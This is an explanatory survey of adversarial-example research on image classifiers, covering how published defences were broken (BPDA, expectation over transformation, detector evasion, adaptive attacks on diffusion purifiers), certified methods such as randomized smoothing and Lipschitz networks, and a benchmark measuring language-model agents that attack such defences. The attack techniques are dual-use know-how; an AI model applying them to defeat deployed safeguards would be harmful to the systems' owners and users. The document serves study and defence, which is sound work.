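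A few robust models in Bunzel's survey beat their matched baseline, by up to 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under the L2 budget and 0.39 on ImageNet. Neither margin is convincing evidence that the trade-off has disappeared. The CIFAR-10 margin comes from a baseline with a related architecture, and no model in that table with an exactly matching baseline shows a gain. The ImageNet baselines were trained with an older recipe, although a better one exists for the same networks.

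Human performance is another reason to doubt that accuracy and robustness must conflict on photographs, since people recognize clean pictures well and classified most of the attacked ones correctly. But the attacks were designed to fool a network, and nobody computed the worst perturbation for a human viewer, so the 90.46% isn't a human robust accuracy. The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the proof: every known way of training against attacks lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and the loss on CIFAR-10 has shrunk as data and methods improved.

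### Robustness in another norm

Training against L-infinity perturbations does not include attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. RobustBench's L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is enough to change a single colour value by 127 levels out of 255. The same budget spread evenly over the picture changes each value by only 2.3 levels, well within the L-infinity limit of 8, so the training does cover some L2 attacks.

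Huang and colleagues took networks trained at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and tested them in both the L-infinity and L2 norms. The WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images had a robust accuracy of 70.69% in L-infinity and 69.78% in L2. Bunzel lists an average of 76.36% for models on RobustBench's L2 table and 87.28% for the top model. Much of the robustness from L-infinity training carries over to L2, but networks trained for L2 do considerably better there.

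Progress in one norm doesn't guarantee progress in the other. The redesigned network of 2023 gained 0.38 points over the standard one in the L-infinity norm but lost 1.07 in the L2 norm. On ImageNet, two networks of different designs were about equally robust under an L-infinity budget of 4/255, with 54.34% and 54.88%, but scored 43.54% and 50.75% under an L2 budget of 2.0. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that for ten models from the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table, the gap between the L-infinity score and the score under the worst of several norms averaged 23.5 points. The L-infinity score can therefore greatly overstate a model's robustness to an attacker who can choose the norm.

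## The defences of ICLR 2018 and how they failed

Adversarial training was one of several defences presented in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested the nine defences whose designers claimed robustness against a white-box attacker but offered no proof. They counted 13 defence papers at the conference in total, according to the slides for their talk. They kept each paper's own dataset and budget, so any drop in accuracy pointed to a fault in the original evaluation.

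Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. Like the earlier defensive distillation, they kept useful gradients from the attack but did not correct the classifier's errors. Six failed completely and one partially. A dash in the table means that Athalye and colleagues quote no comparable figure from the original paper.

| Defence | Problem with the gradient | Dataset | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy re-measured |
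|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | shattered | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
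| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing | MNIST | – | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

The perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 is about 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, except for cascade adversarial training, where it is about 4/255. The claims for cascade training held up only because its designers had attacked it properly and claimed little robustness. Ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% accuracy at about 4/255.

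### Shattered gradients: approximating the backward pass

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break up the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. As a colour value rises, its encoding stays constant and then jumps at the next threshold. The slope is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so backpropagation gives an attacker no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues call such missing or incorrect gradients shattered.

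Their remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Let g be the step that spoils the gradient and f the rest of the network. The attacker runs the real g on the forward pass, but on the backward pass treats it as a similar, smooth function. If g is meant to clean up a picture, its output is close to its input, and the attacker can simply use the identity:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

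The attacker cleans the picture, computes the network's gradient at the cleaned version and uses that gradient to change the original. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a gradual ramp. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real g, because using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend.

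BPDA reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 1% at half the usual perturbation budget. The version with adversarial training fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone, because its designers had used a weak attack to compute the training perturbations. The original paper had already reported that perturbations transferred from another network cut this version's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attack should never do less damage than a transferred one, so the designers' attack must have missed perturbations that fool the network.

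The input transformations include JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels. BPDA with the identity function defeats both. Two other transformations also make random choices, which the attacker must handle as well. One drops random pixels and fills them in, and the other rebuilds the picture from patches of clean pictures.

### Stochastic gradients: averaging over the randomness

A randomized defence processes the same picture differently each time. A gradient computed on one run may point in a direction that doesn't help on the next. Attackers can instead maximize the average loss over the defence's random choices t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so they can estimate it from k runs:

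$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(t_i(x),y)$$

This is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker needs to know the distribution of the random choices but not their outcomes.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units in every layer, and units with small values are more likely to be switched off. Its designers tested it against an attack that takes a single gradient step. An attack that takes many steps, averaging ten gradients at each, reduced its accuracy to 9% at half the usual perturbation budget and to zero at the full budget.

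Random resizing and padding scales a 299 × 299 pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at random in a 331 × 331 frame, which gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position. The designers had attacked a small fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". But an attacker can estimate the average over all combinations by drawing a fresh random sample at each step. Athalye and colleagues did this with EOT and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted a picture as broken only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

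### Vanishing gradients: rewriting the computation

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN purify a picture before classifying it. Both use a generative model, a network that has learned what the training pictures look like. PixelDefend searches near the input for the picture to which its model assigns the highest probability. Defense-GAN searches for the closest picture that its generator can produce. The idea is that the perturbation moves the picture away from the real data and the search brings it back.

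To differentiate through such a search, the attacker has to treat all its steps as one extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control as it passes back through them. The general remedy is to rewrite the computation without the search. Suppose h is a differentiable function whose outputs the purifier g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then write the picture as h(z) and optimise z instead of the picture itself.

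For Defense-GAN, h is the generator. Athalye and colleagues found pictures the generator could produce that looked like the original digit but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect purifier would return these pictures unchanged, so in principle the defence gives no protection. The real purifier is imperfect and alters them, which spoils the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of pictures. They also used BPDA on PixelDefend, where adding the purifier to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

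### Detectors and the attacker who moves second

Some designers had given up on classifying attacked pictures correctly and tried only to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first does not know that there is a detector, the second knows its parameters, and the third knows only how it was trained. Six did much worse than reported even against the first attacker, because their designers had tested them on weaker attacks. Against the second attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

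The most direct approach is to train a second network on clean and attacked pictures. On MNIST, one such detector caught 98% of the pictures made with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attacker can defeat it by treating "adversarial" as an extra label. Suppose the classifier gives scores Z₁ to Z_N to its N labels, and the detector's output D is positive when it flags a picture. The extra label gets the score

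$$Z_{N+1}(x) = \big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_{i\le N} Z_i(x)$$

This is the highest score exactly when D is positive. The attacker then runs the usual attack on the combined network and aims for one of the original labels. The attack succeeded on every picture and raised the average L2 norm of the change from 2.05 to 2.31. To test the third attacker against a similar detector, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy on separate data, and 98% of the perturbations they computed on it fooled the original.

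Detectors of this kind learn to recognise traits of the examples that particular attacks produce. Those attacks were not designed to avoid these traits, so high accuracy on their output does not show that every adversarial example has them. Once the detector is fixed, an attacker can add its output to the objective and search for a picture that fools both the classifier and the detector. The designer has to guard against every such picture in advance, because the attacker needs only one.

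Some apparent traits of attacked pictures came from the dataset. One detection method relied on attacked MNIST digits varying in directions where clean digits barely do. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always black in clean digits and slightly grey after an attack. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10. Another detector flagged pictures whose inner representation was far from that of the training pictures in the assigned class. It worked on MNIST, where evading it raised the average L2 norm of the change to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the detector rated 80% of the attacked pictures as *more* typical than the originals.

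The detector among the ICLR 2018 defences used local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how an input's distances to its neighbours are distributed. It missed adversarial examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence, even though the examples were not designed to evade the detector.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time is unlimited, a defence that may reject attacked images can withstand at most twice as large a perturbation as one that must classify them correctly.

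He considers a classifier that may also reject. It is robust on a picture x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every picture within ε of x. Rejecting a clean picture counts as an error, so a detector can't score well by rejecting everything. Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that always answers:

1. Run the detector on the input x̂, which may be perturbed. If it gives a label, return that label.
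2. If it rejects, search for a picture x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of x′.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose the attacker moved x̂ by at most ε/2 from a picture x on which the detector is robust. The search in the second step can't come up empty, because x itself is within reach and the detector accepts it. Whatever x′ the search finds also lies close to x:

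$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector is robust within distance ε, so a picture it accepts there must have the right label. The classifier built from the detector is therefore robust at ε/2 wherever the detector is robust at ε. A similar construction turns a robust classifier at ε/2 into a detector at ε. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

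For a neural network, the search in the second step is intractable, so the construction does not give a practical classifier. The proof is still useful for checking published claims, because the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data, not of computing power, limits robust classifiers. If so, a claim about a detector at ε deserves as much suspicion as the same claim about a classifier at ε/2.

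Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any known. One had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that budget, 1.45. Another paper reported results on MNIST at a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. The theorem does not prove such claims false, since the detectors' designers might have made a breakthrough without noticing. But results backed by proofs fit the factor of two well. A certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that budget, 8/255.

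### Thirteen defences tested by their own designers

By 2020 almost every defence paper included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose 13 defences from recent leading conferences and lowered the robustness of every one. Twelve of the 13 teams replied and confirmed the results. The table shows six of the defences, all on CIFAR-10. The budget is about 8/255 except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01.

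| Defence | How it works | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | several networks each supply part of a code for the label | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | several networks learn to differ on the wrong labels | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | averages the answers for blends with other pictures | about 57% | 43.9% |
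| ME-Net, with adversarial training | drops random pixels and reconstructs them | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | one adversarially trained detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for this, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. The original evaluation of the diverse ensemble ran PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. Three attempts per picture brought it to 7%. A different attack, which works back from a misclassified picture as the boundary attack does, reduced it to zero.

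K-winners-take-all is designed to mask gradients. Tiny changes to the picture alter which values survive in each layer, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the overall slope by averaging gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the picture. As with thermometer encoding, adding the defence to adversarial training left the network much less robust than adversarial training alone. Adding ME-Net also reduced robustness, but by less.

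Other evaluations failed because the attack optimized the wrong objective. In the asymmetrical method, the classifier picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the picture if that score is too low. The designers attacked it by maximizing the highest score among the wrong classes. This could raise all the scores together without changing the label, so even a perfect search might have failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and maximized its lead over the others.

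Tramèr and colleagues also broke The Odds Are Odd, a detector that adds noise to a picture and checks how much the classifier's scores change. It catches standard PGD pictures because their confidence is abnormally high, and Carlini-Wagner pictures because they lie abnormally close to the boundary, where noise easily changes the label. To evade it, they picked a clean picture from another class and perturbed the input until its scores matched that picture's. When they also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero. This detector was one of the two that passed Tramèr's later plausibility check, which shows that even a modest claim can be wrong.

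One classifier could be fooled without a perturbation. It draws random numbers for each answer, and when Tramèr and colleagues submitted the same clean picture repeatedly, it gave a wrong label 5% to 10% of the time. Anyone allowed to retry could resubmit a picture until the classifier mislabelled it. All 13 studies had adopted the research setting in which an attacker makes small changes to a given input, and Tramèr and colleagues knew of no deployed system that relied on any of these defences.

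### Checks on an evaluation

Many of the warning signs that these studies list rest on one principle. A stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can, so measured accuracy should never be higher under the stronger attack. If it is, the stronger attack isn't working properly. This allows several comparisons:

- many gradient steps should do at least as much damage as one step
- a white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a black-box attack
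- a gradient attack should find errors wherever 100,000 random perturbations within the budget find one
- an attack designed for the defence should clearly beat one that ignores it
- a larger budget should never leave higher accuracy, and a much larger one should leave much lower accuracy

True robust accuracy never rises as the attacker grows stronger, so the last comparison checks whether the measured accuracy does. Attacks with no limit on their budget should always succeed.

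The paper on error-correcting codes plotted such a curve and cited its steep fall as evidence against gradient masking. But the curve showed nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every CIFAR-10 picture into the same grey square, so no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time. The defence's implementation computed logarithms and exponentials in an order that caused rounding errors, and removing those steps restored the gradient.

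Comparing a claim with human performance also helps. One team reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST after an attacker had changed 55 pixels, although changing 25 is enough to alter which digit people see.

Passing these checks is only weak evidence that a defence works. The published evaluation of The Odds Are Odd showed no clear warning signs, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the asymmetrical method to withstand attack. A weak defence can also happen to stop AutoAttack, as it can any fixed set of attacks. AutoAttack's designers had run it on four of the 13 defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

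### Purification with diffusion models

Later purifiers replaced the generative models of PixelDefend and Defense-GAN with diffusion models. DiffPure (2022) proposed adding random noise to the picture, which masks a small perturbation, then using a diffusion model to remove both before passing the result to an ordinary classifier. Nie and colleagues, who wrote the paper, reported higher robust accuracy than that of the adversarially trained networks of the time.

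Diffusion purification combines two of the difficulties from 2018. The noise makes the gradient random, and the many denoising steps make the computation very deep. Later evaluators lowered the reported scores by computing gradients through the denoising steps more accurately and averaging them over the noise.

*DiffHammer* (2024) argues that averaging across random runs can fail because different runs can require conflicting changes to the picture, and the average may then help with none of them. Its attack concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool. The paper also evaluates each picture over several submissions, since an attacker who can resubmit needs the classifier to fail only once. The score therefore depends on the number of submissions chosen, as it would for the classifier that sometimes mislabelled clean pictures.

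Diffusion models have a more secure role in randomized smoothing, where they remove noise before classification and a proof covers the result.

### Can language models do the attacker's work?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand. Language-model agents, which can read a paper, write code and test it, offer a new way to automate such attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well they do this. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises but only 37% of those taken from real research code.

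In a preprint of the same paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the benchmark. They filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code and tried to run each one. Most still did not run after a few hours of work, often because of outdated software or missing instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The 24 exercises come from a Google course on evaluating robustness. For each defence, an agent receives a description and the code, and must produce pictures that fool the classifier.

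The exercises are also real defences from the literature, but the course's creators rewrote them to be as short and clear as possible, so an agent can quickly find the part that matters. Research code is often disorganized and poorly documented, and the agent has to work out which part implements the paper's idea before it can attack the defence. The gap suggests that agents struggle more to understand unfamiliar code than to grasp the principles of the attack, although the two sets contain different defences.

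Results on the exercises were a poor guide to results on real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, and Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises but only 30% of the real defences. Some of the defences already had published breaks, which the models might have seen in training. But giving the agents the relevant attack papers barely improved their success rates. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these rates probably understate what current agents can do.

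## Randomized smoothing on ImageNet

A proof of robustness also covers attacks that nobody has tried, but proofs about large networks are hard to obtain. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, report that exact methods, which determine whether a damaging perturbation exists, had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Networks for ImageNet are far larger. Their method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. The proof applies to this vote and doesn't require analysing the network.

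### A vote over noisy copies

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives a picture x the label

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to each of the picture's values. Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least p_A among the noisy copies, and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. Then g gives the same label to every picture within an L2 distance of

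$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The label probabilities add up to 1, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A. Substituting this bound for p_B simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error, but here it gives a guarantee about the vote.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and at least 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.64. If the engineer also knew that no other label had a probability above 5%, the radius would be 0.73.

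On an ImageNet picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius. The noise is plainly visible, and a network trained only on clean pictures often misclassifies the noisy copies. The formula would still hold for that network, but p_A would be low and the radius small or zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on pictures with the same level of noise. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues confirm that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, 2026).

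### Why no nearby picture changes the vote

When an attacker adds δ to the picture, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ. If there are only two labels, the attacker succeeds when f gives the right label to less than half of the shifted cloud. In the example, the engineer knows only that f is right on at least 90% of the original cloud. Of all the classifiers that meet this condition, the proof finds the one that does worst on the shifted cloud.

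That classifier makes errors on 10% of the original cloud, all of them where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. The ratio of the shifted density to the original depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance, so the errors fill the whole region beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The argument resembles the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

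With a flat boundary, only a noisy copy's position along δ matters, as in the formula of Ford and colleagues, so a boundary that leaves 90% of the original cloud on the correct side is 1.28σ from the picture. After the shift, the share on the correct side is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of norm 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the copies with the right label, and one of norm 0.5 leaves at least 61%. At a norm of 0.64, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so the vote could change.

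The radius R can't be improved without knowing more about f, because the worst-case classifier in the proof could be f itself. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any perturbation outside the L2 ball of radius R, the vote changes for some base classifier with the same two probabilities. For a linear base classifier, R is exactly the distance to the nearest error. For a neural network, the vote may be stable well beyond R, but proving that would require more information about f than these two probabilities.

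### Sampling, confidence and abstention

For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the engineer estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues certify a picture as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on the label's true probability, using a method that sets the bound too high at most once in a thousand times.
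4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are labelled "cat", the lower bound is about 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. Sampling reduces the radius only slightly here, but it also limits how large the radius can be. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies and about 3.2σ for 10,000.

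Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a GPU of the time, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 test images. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 images in the usual ImageNet evaluation set would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

Predicting a label without certifying a radius is much faster, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. The procedure compares the counts of the two leading labels and abstains if the lead could be due to chance. At σ = 0.25 it abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly smaller than R, which can reduce the right label's share to just over half, so that it still has a majority but the procedure will usually abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the right label keeps a clear lead.

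Some researchers are trying to avoid the repeated passes altogether. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict how the noisy copies would vote, then calibrates its predictions to give certified radii that hold with high probability. Lin and colleagues approximate the vote from a single pass by treating the network as linear close to the picture. They sample from the approximate distribution, so a guarantee also requires that the approximation doesn't overstate p_A, for which they offer a separate theoretical argument.

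### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

More noise (a larger σ) allows larger certified radii, but the base classifier makes more mistakes. In the original experiments, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 had a clean accuracy of 67% and certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5. It could not certify any picture at a radius of 1, because the largest radius it could certify was 3.8σ, or 0.95. With σ = 1, the classifier could certify some pictures at a radius of 3, but its clean accuracy fell to 44%.

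In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used denoised smoothing, which splits the base classifier's work between two networks. A diffusion model removes the noise from each copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The proof holds for any base classifier, including this combination. Both networks can be existing models, with no further training.

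A diffusion model expects a picture that has been scaled down by √α_t and mixed with noise of variance 1 − α_t, where α_t falls from step to step as the noise grows. Dividing by the scale factor shows which step matches the smoothing noise:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

Carlini and colleagues find this step, scale the noisy picture to match, and use the model to estimate the clean picture in one pass instead of the usual stages. The estimate is blurry but mostly faithful to the original. The staged process adds new noise at each stage and produces sharper pictures, but it tends to introduce false details that mislead the classifier. Using one pass per copy also reduces computation, which matters when each picture needs 10,000 copies.

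Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) merged the two networks into one again in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They first trained a vision transformer to produce nearly the same internal description for versions of a picture with slightly different amounts of noise, and different descriptions for different pictures. They then trained it to label noisy pictures directly.

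The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius. The third column lists the best result among the earlier methods that Carlini and colleagues compared.

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best before denoising with diffusion | Carlini and colleagues | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 64.0% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 51.2% |
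| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 40.0% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 32.6% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% | – |

No single classifier achieves all the figures in a column. With a noise level of σ = 0.25, the diffusion method has a clean accuracy of 82.8% and certifies 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 1. With σ = 1, its clean accuracy falls to 60.0% and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 falls to 50.0%. An engineer has to choose the noise level before knowing how large the attacker's changes will be.

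Diffusion denoising helps most at small radii. High noise levels remove so much information from the image that the diffusion model sometimes fills in features of another class. At a radius of 3, denoising scores ten points lower than the best method trained for the purpose.

Lei and colleagues report a higher certified accuracy than the diffusion method at every radius, but they compared their model with their own reproduction of that method, which used a smaller classifier and certified 61.0% at a radius of 0.5. The original diffusion method, whose classifier reaches 88.6% accuracy on clean pictures, is still ahead at radii of 0.5 and 1. One paper certified only 500 pictures and the other only 1,000, so gaps of two or three points could be chance. The improvement in speed is clearer. On the same graphics card, the reproduced diffusion method took nearly four minutes to classify 10,000 noisy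 copies, while a smaller version of Lei and colleagues' network, which certified 62.6% at a radius of 0.5, took six seconds.

These radii are small for pictures with 150,528 values. A change with an L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly over the picture, shifts each value by a third of a level on the 0-to-255 scale. A radius of 1 is close to the size of successful attacks on an undefended network, where the Carlini-Wagner attack changed ImageNet pictures by 0.96 on average to give them a randomly chosen wrong label.

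CIFAR-10 allows a rough comparison with adversarial training. At an L2 budget of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of test pictures after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised pictures. The best adversarially trained network in RobustBench's L2 table has 87.28% accuracy under attack at the same budget. The true gap may be smaller, because 65.5% is a lower bound on robust accuracy and 87.28% is an upper bound.

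### Lipschitz bounds

A certificate can also come from the network itself, if its output can't change quickly. A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than Kr. Suppose the sign of a score again decides between "cat" and "dog". To change the answer, an attacker has to bring the score to zero, which takes a perturbation at least as large as the score's absolute value divided by K. With a score of 0.8 and a K of 1, every perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.8 leaves the answer unchanged. With more than two labels, the same reasoning gives a radius for the winning label's lead over each of the others, and the smallest of these is the certified radius.

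It is hard to find a small K that is valid for the whole network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but it is often too large to be useful. If each of 32 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the product is above 400,000, even if no real input is stretched by every layer. Researchers therefore build networks from layers that preserve distances, such as layers that multiply their input by an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects it.

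*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Earlier methods computed orthogonal matrices from unconstrained ones, which was slow. LipNeXt instead adjusts the orthogonal matrices directly during training, using small rotations. It also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of some channels by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution that acts on one channel and preserves all distances must be a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

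LipNeXt trained separate ImageNet networks for two radii. For a radius of 1, clean accuracy was 41.0% and certified accuracy was 22.4%. For 36/255, or about 0.14, they were 57.0% and 41.2%. The result at a radius of 1 is a large improvement over the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison, which certified 14.2%. However, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser certifies 54.3% at that radius, with a clean accuracy of 77.1%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to LipNeXt because the smoothing result uses networks trained on additional images, but the original smoothed classifier still certified 37% without them.

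More parameters may narrow the gap. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers.

A Lipschitz network is less accurate, but it certifies a picture in one ordinary pass with no chance of a sampling error. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this rate would take many more noisy copies. But by the formula for a unanimous vote, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius, or reduces the largest radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ with the same number. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depends little on α, so the number of passes is a stronger objection to smoothing than the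 chance of error.

### Interval bounds for L-infinity budgets

Gaussian smoothing and LipNeXt both certify L2 distances. Interval bound propagation is more direct for an L-infinity budget. It replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each unit in the network could take. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted label.

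For a single layer of weighted sums, each range is exact. Deeper in the network the ranges become too wide, because the method ignores how the values depend on one another. If two units copy the same pixel and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2ε to 2ε. These errors build up over many layers until the ranges for all the labels overlap and the method certifies nothing.

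Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe the consequences in *Position*, a paper that questions the security value of certificates. Engineers have to add a training-loss term that keeps the ranges narrow, and they can use only certain network designs. A related technique, convex relaxation, encloses the possible values in tighter shapes but is less general. The computing time and memory for both methods grow so quickly that neither is practical for complex networks or high-dimensional images. Smoothing avoids these restrictions, so it became the main way to certify ImageNet classifiers.

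### Why an L2 certificate gives little L-infinity protection

The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 in the L-infinity norm allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 6.1, about ten times the certified radius of 0.64 in the worked example. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.64, spread evenly over the picture, changes each value by 0.4 of a level out of 255, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Even a radius of 3 covers an even change of just under two levels per value, and only 13% to 23% of pictures have a certified radius that large.

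The shortfall arises because the two budgets have different shapes. An L-infinity budget of ε is a box around the picture, and an L2 ball that covers the box must reach its corners, which are at an L2 distance of ε√d. With the same noise and the same p_A, the certified L2 radius doesn't depend on d, so the L-infinity budget it covers shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. A better proof from the same information can't certify a larger L-infinity budget, because the region that the two probabilities certify is exactly an L2 ball.

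Taking enough noisy copies to cover the corners at 4/255 is unrealistic. With σ = 1, the standard deviation of the noise on each value equals the full range from black to white, and a radius of 6.1 still requires p_A to be within about one billionth of 1. Even if every noisy copy got the right label, establishing this with 99.9% confidence would take more than ten billion copies. More noise would reduce that number but destroy more of the picture.

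Larger pictures tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels into one divides the noise's standard deviation by four, so a 224 × 224 picture can carry four times as much noise as a 56 × 56 picture and still be about as recognizable after shrinking. Cohen and colleagues use this to argue that σ, and with it the certified radius, can increase with resolution. But √d also increases fourfold, so the larger radius only keeps the L-infinity guarantee, which limits the change to each value, about the same.

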